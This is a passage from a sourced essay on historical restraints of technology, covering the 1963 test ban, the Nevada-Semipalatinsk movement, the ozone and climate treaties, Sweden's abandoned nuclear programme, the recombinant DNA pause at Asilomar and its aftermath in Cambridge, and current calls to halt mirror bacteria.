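Detection technology helps explain what the treaty covered. Other countries can collect debris that drifts across borders from an explosion in the air, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would not accept as many visits as the Americans demanded, so the negotiators left underground tests out. But a treaty designed only to calm parents might also have allowed underground tests, since they released far less fallout. The treaty's terms therefore don't show whether verification or protest mattered more.

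A ban also suited countries that already had the bomb, because having to test underground would make it harder for others to develop a first weapon. Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. France and China, which were still developing theirs, refused to sign.

Public pressure probably had its greatest effect in making atmospheric testing a problem that governments had to solve, as one would expect from research on movements. It had less influence on the solution. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet Union used its testing pause of 1962–64 partly to prepare for underground testing.

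The treaty also removed the grievance that had brought most people into the movement. Wittner told Waging Nonviolence that many supporters assumed their governments were now dealing with the danger, and that the peace movement turned to Vietnam. Even so, the superpowers never resumed atmospheric testing. They had little reason to, because they could develop new weapons by testing underground.

### The Kazakh movement against nuclear testing

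People living near the main Soviet test site, outside Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, remained at risk after 1963. On 12 and 17 February 1989, radioactive gas escaped during underground tests there. According to *Long live the test ban* (Kruzman, 2024), a pilot from a nearby air base told Olzhas Suleimenov about the leaks. Suleimenov was a poet and member of the Soviet parliament who was running for re-election. On 26 February, he demanded on television that the government close the site. Thousands of people then met in the Kazakh capital and founded what became the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement. Suleimenov included the American test site because he expected the Soviet government to keep testing as long as the United States did. More than a million people signed the movement's petition, and about 50,000 attended a rally that August.

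The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement often gets the credit for stopping 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing* reports that the Soviet Union admitted this in December of that year. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) quotes the same figure from Igor Krupko of a UNESCO centre in Almaty. The figure is consistent with the seven tests that took place at Semipalatinsk in 1989, but three of those came before the movement existed. The Soviet Union had carried out only 16 tests nationwide in 1988, so 18 at one site would have been a marked increase. The movement's own *Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990) lists tests, rallies and meetings with ministers but no such admission.

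Some of the cancellations also had other causes. Suleimenov told the Los Angeles Times in March 1989 that the authorities had dropped the March and April tests because of the gas leak (*Soviet Group Seeks Total A-Test Ban*). e-history.kz's *Is this the end of nuclear tests?* records that on 20 February, six days before Suleimenov's broadcast, the regional Communist Party chief, Keshirim Boztaev, had asked Moscow to suspend or sharply reduce the explosions. So even if the plan for 18 tests was real, the movement probably stopped fewer than 11.

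There is better evidence that the movement affected later planned tests. In October 1989 miners in Karaganda threatened to strike unless testing stopped. Dmitriyev (1989), in *Semipalatinsk-Nevada as viewed by a people's deputy of the USSR*, quotes Suleimenov as saying that, because of the movement's rallies, there would be no more explosions at Semipalatinsk that year. Early in 1990, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the government offered to stop after 27 more tests and close the site by 1993, but the movement refused. The Soviet Union then carried out only one more test, in October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the pause before that test to Mikhail Gorbachev's search for an accommodation with the United States. He had also suspended testing from 1985 to 1987, before the Kazakh protests. But if his government still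 wanted 27 tests in 1990, diplomacy alone is not a convincing explanation.

The movement also benefited from divisions among Soviet leaders. According to the movement's chronology, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported its demands. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who became Kazakhstan's leader in 1989, backed the protests while seeking more autonomy from Moscow. Kruzman writes that by early 1991 Moscow had agreed to reduce testing but not to end it. A failed coup against Gorbachev that August gave Nazarbayev the chance to close the site, which he did by decree on 29 August. The decree, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Kazakhstan Closes Nuclear Testing Range*, cited "the demands of the Kazakh public".

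Togzhan Kassenova, an expert on nuclear politics, told Kruzman that the importance of the movement's legacy "cannot be overestimated", though plans to limit testing predated it. She argued that even a few more years of tests would have done harm. The harm avoided in those years seems the right measure of the movement's effect, since the Soviet collapse might well have closed the site soon anyway. Wittner overstates that effect when he credits the movement with closing the Soviet test "sites", because Russia kept Novaya Zemlya.

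Nazarbayev later sent Suleimenov abroad as an ambassador, and the movement faded. The Semipalatinsk site still stayed closed, because Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory and had nothing left to test.

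## The view that costs, substitutes and military value decide

Some observers think restrictions depend less on scientists or protesters than on how much governments would lose by giving up the technology. A warning or a protest may prompt a ban, they argue, but governments agree to it only when they would lose little, either because a substitute exists or because the technology was never worth much to them. Kazakhstan could keep its test site closed because it had given up its nuclear weapons, and Nixon could renounce biological weapons because his own forces hardly wanted them. If these observers are right, similar warnings should be less likely to succeed the more governments stand to lose.

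### Two treaties and their price

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compared two treaties that come close to such an experiment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gases of industrialised countries. Both dealt with long-lasting gases that came mainly from rich countries and that no country could control alone. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein attributed the difference mainly to the costs and benefits that Americans expected each treaty to have for their own country.

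| Treaty | US benefits if all parties complied | US benefits if it acted alone | US costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) | 12 | 0 | 325 |

The Montreal figures came from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of the chemicals. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had made them. For Kyoto, Sunstein used work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for developing countries. Their estimates of the American cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission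 permits.

Party politics does not explain the contrast. Ronald Reagan, who was not an environmentalist, signed the ozone treaty. In 1997, when Bill Clinton was president, the Senate passed a resolution against any climate treaty that spared developing countries, and no senator opposed it. European governments had resisted deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, which their firms exported, but several of them accepted climate targets they had already nearly met. By 1997 Germany's emissions were 10 percent below their 1990 level, because East German industry had collapsed after reunification.

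But the dollar figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The ozone estimate included deaths far into the 22nd century and used a low discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future benefits. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower rate would also greatly raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. The difference in costs is harder to attribute to these choices, because most of the costs come earlier.

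Sunstein suggests only that senators had a rough sense of the bargain, not that they studied these tables, and he warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that far more kinds of activity cause climate change than cause ozone depletion, so the two problems are not really alike. His objection weakens the comparison as an experiment but not the argument about cost, because a problem with more sources is usually more expensive to fix.

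### When a treaty enforces itself

Even a worthwhile treaty can fail if each country would rather leave the effort to others. No world government can make a state join a treaty or obey it, so the treaty has to give states reasons to do both. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that an effective climate treaty must attract members and get them to comply while demanding large cuts in emissions. Negotiators who solve one of these problems often make another worse. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan would not ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, and this concession weakened the treaty.

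Suppose, for example, that each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and that each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one making it. If all of them cut, each receives 400 for a cost of 10. But a country that drops out saves 10 and loses only 4. The other 99 would still be better off if they all kept cutting than if they all stopped, so they cannot credibly threaten to stop.

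Only a treaty with three members is stable here. Each member receives 12 for a cost of 10. If one left, the other two would receive only 8 for the same cost and would stop cutting, so the one that left would lose as well. A treaty would depend on all 100 members staying only if each cut were worth about 0.1 to each country, but then even full cooperation would bring almost no gain. Barrett had reached the same conclusion in earlier mathematical work, which showed that a self-enforcing treaty can include every country only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

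Treaties can escape this trap by changing countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol banned trade between members and non-members in the restricted chemicals and in products containing them, and from 1990 rich members paid the compliance costs of poorer ones. Members had a reason to enforce the ban, because it would keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, the threat of the ban was enough, and members never had to impose it. That makes the threat's effect hard to measure, since some countries might have joined anyway.

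Kyoto's main penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too many was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit before agreeing to that period's target, or miss the target again. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target.

Barrett agrees that the ozone problem was unusually favourable, with large benefits and modest costs, but he writes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy "only in hindsight". In his account, the negotiators were partly responsible for keeping costs low. In January 2024, he and his co-authors were still recommending narrow, binding climate agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol, according to Project Syndicate.

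### Weapons, rivals and the claim that spread is inevitable

The military form of the argument is that states ban weapons they can do without. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones fits this pattern. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) extends the point to all technology. Barnett and his colleagues think the United States could nearly abandon nuclear power because coal, gas and other fuels did the same job for about the same price. They consider the true test to be a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed and stockpiled despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite Britain's failure to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early 19th century, and American controls on encryption software, which collapsed within five years in the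 1990s.

The three men have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work. Their list consists largely of failed restrictions, which is the selection problem Geddes described, in reverse. Their main example, nuclear weapons, is ambiguous because states abandoned so many weapons programmes. They accept human cloning as a counterexample but argue that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They may be right about cloning, but if they can always say afterwards that a restricted technology was not valuable enough, no case could prove them wrong. A fair test needs evidence of what people thought the technology was worth before they gave it up.

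Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, draws on a longer stretch of history in *The Coming Wave* (2023) to argue that for technologies with uses throughout the economy, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire held out against the printing press until 1727, Japan shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactured goods, but all three eventually gave in. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception and notes that they are difficult to build. His examples support his claim about the long run, but they also show that some societies kept out useful technologies for longer than any modern arms treaty has existed.

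The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a way to reconcile these two facts. He argues that military and economic competition acts on technology somewhat as natural selection acts on species. States that adopt a powerful technology can conquer or outproduce those that refuse it, and others copy them out of fear, so the technology spreads even if nobody planned it. But Dafoe thinks this holds mainly across many societies and long periods. Over a few years or decades, particular groups can have considerable influence over what people build. If he is right, restraint should last longest where a state has few serious rivals or where the rivals give up the same technology together.

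### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas has collected evidence against the idea that technologies inevitably spread, and he presented some of it in his essay for Verfassungsblog. In an online comment, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further study.

Some of these cases support the cost view, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. Others fit it badly. By Maas's account, English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, though it had no obvious use.

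One objection is that some of the technologies were never viable. Maas notes that electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, thought this cultural explanation far too weak and blamed the batteries. He noted that the energy they could store for their weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The battery explanation is stronger, because touring requires range, which depends on the battery.

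Maas replies that people often decide only in hindsight that a technology was not viable. He finds a few cases where the danger, treaty commitments, a state's reputation or public pressure seem to have been decisive. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on technology in premodern societies, he warns that dismissing every awkward case as irrelevant can make a theory impossible to disprove.

His list shows that the course of technology is less fixed than Suleyman suggests. It is weaker evidence about restrictions, because many entries are delays that nobody intended. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because no one had thought of it.

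### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden is a harder test for the cost view, because it could probably have built a weapon that its military leaders wanted. It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. In Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), Thomas Jonter of Stockholm University traces the public debate to a 1954 report by the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, who recommended acquiring nuclear weapons, mainly for use against an invasion but also to deter one. By 1955 the Conservatives supported the idea and the Liberals were open to it, while the governing Social Democrats were divided, with a pacifist wing.

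Sweden had plenty of uranium and learned how to make nuclear weapons. Johan Wennstrom writes in the Spectator that Sweden's Lansen aircraft could in theory have carried small nuclear bombs to Soviet-controlled ports on the Baltic. But Sweden never completed the reactor meant to produce most of its military plutonium, and it had no plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel. It had much of the equipment it needed and was probably a few years away from a bomb.

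Much of Sweden's nuclear weapons work continued as research into protection against nuclear attack. Johan Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that such research overlaps with weapons design because defenders benefit from knowing how a detonator works. The overlap makes it hard to say exactly when the weapons programme ended, but he is confident it was over by the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

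Military doubts were part of the reason Sweden did not build a nuclear bomb. Bergenäs reports that the government and the armed forces jointly concluded that a bomb would probably draw attention to the country. A small arsenal might have pulled Sweden into a nuclear war it could otherwise have avoided. American protection may also have been a substitute. Wennstrom writes that the United States promised a nuclear guarantee, but Bergenäs attributes the idea of such a deal only to "some analysts".

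The bomb was also expensive. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) concludes that a neutral state could not afford both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. According to International Policy Digest, the Federation of Social Democratic Women and parts of the military warned that a bomb would mean cuts to social services and other defence spending.

The party leadership also worried that a decision to build the bomb would split the Social Democrats. Many Swedes had favoured a bomb in the 1950s, but opposition was widespread by the 1960s. The long delay before a final decision gave opponents time to organise and officers time to see how much of their budget the bomb would take.

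The cost view can explain much of Sweden's decision to give up the bomb, although the weapon would have had some military value. Swedish leaders disagreed about how much, and their judgments depended partly on whether they expected American help. Public opposition probably made it politically harder to go ahead, but it is much less clear that opposition would have stopped the programme if the armed forces had remained united behind it.

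### How politics changes the price

Supporters of the cost view can accept that people judge cost and usefulness partly on political grounds. Sunstein himself writes about perceived costs, whether or not the estimates were right. In Sweden, spending on a bomb competed with spending on welfare, which mattered more because the Social Democrats were in power. A Conservative government might have accepted the same cost.

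Such judgements can also change long after a decision. Sweden has not revived its weapons programme, and OSW finds no political or public support for a Swedish bomb today. But Swedish leaders now see more use in allies' nuclear weapons. Since Sweden joined NATO in 2024, its politicians have discussed letting allies station nuclear weapons on Swedish territory in wartime, which would break with decades of policy.

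Restrictions can lower the cost of later restrictions, because a firm that expects a ban has a reason to develop a substitute, as DuPont did for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In reply to Barnett and his colleagues, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that they also overlook that humanity may get better at coordinating its decisions. Barrett is more cautious. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he says treaties can give self-interested states a reason to cooperate, but he finds that most treaties fail to change what states do.

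## The recombinant DNA moratorium and whether scientists' self-restraint lasts

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA work seems to be limited evidence that people will give up something they value. Some of the biologists who paused badly wanted to do the experiments they put off, but the pause lasted just seven months, and scientists themselves drafted the rules that replaced it. A harder test of those rules came later in the decade, when the technique became valuable to companies and obeying the rules could mean losing a race.

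### The experiment Paul Berg put off

To make recombinant DNA, researchers use a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand at each cut end. These "sticky ends" pair with the ends of any other DNA that EcoRI has cut, and a second enzyme seals the join. Researchers can use this method to insert foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes up the joined molecule will copy the foreign DNA as it multiplies.

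Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying a toxin gene or genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and spread.

In 1971, before anyone had discovered the sticky ends, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning such an experiment using a more laborious method. He worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them for study. She described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack was alarmed that Berg would put the genes "in a bug that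 grows in your gut".

Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and in the autumn postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Mertz's doubts went beyond safety. She had taken a course at MIT on the social dangers of genetic engineering, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes her later view that it was "for society to decide" whether a discovery was to its benefit. In 1972 she helped discover how easily sticky ends join different DNAs, used them to make a hybrid of SV40 and a plasmid, and sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

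Berg's group lost its lead because of its restraint. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined two plasmids and copied the result in *E. coli*. Working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then copied frog DNA in bacteria. This upset Berg because his laboratory had expected to be first.

### From a phone call to a worldwide pause

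In January 1973, Berg helped organise a meeting on tumour viruses, where about 100 scientists found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. But when he had his staff's blood tested, everyone in the laboratory had antibodies to SV40. None of them was ill, but the virus had evidently got past their precautions.

That June Boyer told a conference about the plasmid experiment. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

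Their July letter asked for a halt only to the experiments with toxins, antibiotic resistance and animal viruses. It asked researchers to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but it did not ask them to stop. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause therefore had a narrow scope and a likely end date from the start, which made it easier to comply with.

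Some scientists still gave up work in progress. In a 16-page memorandum to colleagues, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop his own experiments on new bacterial plasmids and argued for stricter limits. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, however, wished that the Academy's statement had been "presented less pompously".

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz's course at MIT and wanted to discuss eugenics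 and the control of research, but they did not.

The participants disagreed sharply even about laboratory safety. A working group on plasmids proposed a long classification of experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without such rules, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked him what had changed in six months. A group on animal viruses thought most work could go ahead under the precautions already used for moderately risky cancer viruses. Its one dissenter, Andrew Lewis of NIH, wanted to wait for safer carriers for the DNA, and a day later the group endorsed safer carriers too.

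The idea of using those carriers made agreement possible. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, as a second barrier if the physical one failed. Some of the researchers stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

On the third evening, lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists and warned them that government would insist on having a say. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to agree among themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement that matched each experiment's risk to one of four levels of containment, which Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists as minimal, low, moderate and high. They also wrote that some experiments should not go ahead yet.

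The next morning an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's proposal: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Just before lunch, Berg called a vote on the whole statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The vote shows that almost everyone preferred these rules to leaving without any, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed about the risk, because they voted under a deadline and after the lawyers' warnings.

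### NIH's rules and the race to clone insulin

The day after the Asilomar meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, and combined it with biological containment. At a public hearing on the draft, different critics wanted more research on the risks first, rules for private companies, or more public representation. Curtiss pointed out that people might think the scientists drafting the rules had a vested interest. NIH still stayed close to its experts' recommendations.

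Commercial interests appeared during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods, although both men had signed the letter calling for restraint. Berg knew about the application, but most people at Asilomar did not. Robert Helling, a co-author of the plasmid experiment, asked Cohen about the application there, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen later argued that Stanford could require companies that used the patent to follow NIH's guidelines. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new technique.

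By then several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, though he believed it had been cleared. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for about a month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Nobody showed that the plasmid was dangerous, but within two years of Asilomar, researchers at a leading laboratory had knowingly continued work that broke their profession's own rules.

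Other competitors obeyed the rules by changing their methods or moving. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which avoided the restrictions on unknown fragments of animal DNA. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The guidelines thus encouraged a method that turned out to be commercially valuable. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory.

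### How far evidence explains the looser rules

In 1977 critics of the research chanted "we will not be cloned" at an Academy forum in Washington. Congress debated bills at length but never passed a law to control recombinant DNA work, so companies without NIH money remained free of federal rules. At the end of 1978, NIH began to relax its guidelines.

New evidence was a substantial reason the rules were relaxed. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of researchers turning K-12 into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and other complex organisms. Bacteria can't remove introns,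 so a bacterium with an unmodified animal gene would probably not make the animal's protein. That greatly weakened one of the fears behind the strictest rules.

Lobbying probably did more than the evidence to defeat the bills. Cohen, for example, campaigned heavily against legislation while Stanford was seeking a patent on his work. But the evidence and the lobbying are hard to separate, since scientists could cite the Falmouth findings against a new law. The bills' defeat also left the decision with NIH, which took advice from a committee made up mostly of biomedical researchers. A separate regulator might have accepted the same evidence and still relaxed the rules more slowly. The relaxation began two years before Ronald Reagan took office, though historians sometimes link the weaker federal rules to his policy of deregulation.

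### Cambridge takes up the question

The scientists' agreement did not settle the matter in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the dispute there turned a question about research policy into one about public health.

Science for the People, the radical scientists' group, had sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies, but participants never formally discussed it. Members in Cambridge then turned to the dangers to people who worked in or lived near laboratories. In spring 1976 the group's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat.

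Harvard was meanwhile planning a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, describing the project as a renovation without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Without the dissident scientists, the council might well have learned of the laboratory too late to intervene.

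Vellucci had built much of his career on fighting Harvard, and he once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But his concern about the laboratory was probably at least partly sincere. His supporters lived among the factories of East Cambridge, and he suspected that his father had died of a work-related disease. At the hearings, he asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in a crowded city. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his home town of Brookline, the dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor.

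The council imposed its three-month moratorium using the power Massachusetts cities had long had to ban threats to public health. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, whereas Science for the People's magazine had reported that it covered only certain experiments. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which worked as a kind of citizens' court. Its members included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders, a former mayor and the Tufts sociologist Sheldon Krimsky.

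The board's report of January 1977 set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering and concentrated on health. The board wanted evidence from experts but did not think experts should decide alone, within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Its members noted that they had never worried that universities might lose grants or researchers. The resulting ordinance banned P4 work, required all other recombinant DNA work to follow NIH's guidelines and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

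Even these modest additions affected researchers. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden work that NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, answered such complaints by saying that researchers who lacked safe enough organisms had a reason to create them. The more important addition was that the ordinance also applied to companies.

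### Why companies came to want the ordinance

In 1978 another ordinance accidentally repealed Cambridge's recombinant DNA rules, which came to light only in 1980. By 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen, a company Gilbert had helped to found, had written to ask about opening a laboratory in Cambridge, and it worked with the city to restore the rules.

Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. It also found that towns without rules could be riskier than Cambridge, because their residents had not yet debated recombinant DNA. One of its executives wrote of "uncertainty in surrounding communities". Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it feared that an annual review of its permit could shut down an expensive plant. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance that required annual inspections instead of annual permit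 reviews, by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed.

The Genetics Institute, another new company, tried nearby Somerville first. Its founder, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, told the public that he "would be willing to swallow anything we make in the lab". About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not reassured, and the city considered banning the research. The company went to Boston, where it met more opposition, and then moved in 1982 to Cambridge, which by then needed jobs and tax revenue. According to the company's chief executive, Vellucci told him privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the firm to come.

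Banks gave companies another reason to favour local rules. Laboratories could cost four times as much as offices and were hard to convert to other uses, so banks worried that local opposition might delay or stop a project. They asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a company. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, later offered towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. The model left approval to the local board of health and avoided public hearings. Scheffler found that ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA by 2024.

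Business groups promoted many of the later ordinances to attract investment, so the ninety can't all be counted as victories for public pressure. Companies valued predictability, and they might have resisted the same rules if those rules had stopped profitable work. Some Californian companies were warier of regulation. Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly because it feared regulation elsewhere, and Cetus stayed in Emeryville after the city passed rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them. Still, residents' objections explain why an unregulated town could seem a bad place to build. In Greater Boston, the rules lasted because public pressure had given companies a reason to keep them.

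### Three verdicts on Asilomar

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy convened the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, and participants later published 27 appeals on how to govern the field. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* summarises Campos's welcome, in which he described three competing views of the 1975 conference there: that it was a model of responsible self-government, that it needlessly disrupted science, and that it was an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

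Admirers can point out that no law required the scientists to stop. Organisers of later meetings on other technologies, including AI, have taken Asilomar as a model. The events at UCSF are a serious objection, because they show that agreement among leading scientists did not bind younger ones who were competing to be first. An admirer could reply that all rules have violators and that NIH soon backed these rules by threatening to withdraw grants. But if the scientists' restraint needed a funding agency to make it last, they were only partly governing themselves.

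Later evidence about danger favored Watson's side, since the disasters people imagined in 1975 did not happen. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that Berg was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued and then relaxed the guidelines, argues that it is unfair to judge the Asilomar conference by what people learned afterwards. That seems right, particularly because the pause was short. The objection from Watson's side is stronger against the most restrictive rules, which delayed some research for years after the conference.

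The best-known recent statement of the third verdict is Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025), which argues that self-regulation may protect scientists' independence for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust". Brandt's *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) adds that people had been debating cloning and eugenics since the 1960s, and that Asilomar narrowed this debate to laboratory safety. The wider questions returned forcefully in West Germany in the 1980s.

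Defenders can answer that a meeting about containment needed people who understood bacteria, and that nobody could have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in three and a half days. Reporters and lawyers also attended, which makes it hard to call the meeting a plot to avoid scrutiny. But leaving out the ethical questions would have been easier to defend if the organisers had arranged to discuss them elsewhere. Cambridge offers some support for Hurlbut. In May 1982, after years of public argument, no residents came to oppose Biogen's plan to expand, though the promise of jobs may have mattered as much as trust. His broader claim is harder to test, because later distrust, such as that of genetically modified food, had other causes too.

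### Mirror bacteria as a current test

Since 2024 scientists have also been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. If it escaped, it could spread without the usual checks and infect people, animals and plants.

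Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on 12 December 2024 for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and backed their warning with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. As in 1974, some of them were giving up their own work. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several had previously worked towards mirror life, and that the group believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. They did not ask, as Berg and his colleagues had, for a pause of a few months while experts wrote safety rules.

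Other institutions soon supported them. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work, according to the news site Ecoticias. Ecoticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror organisms could cause catastrophic harm.

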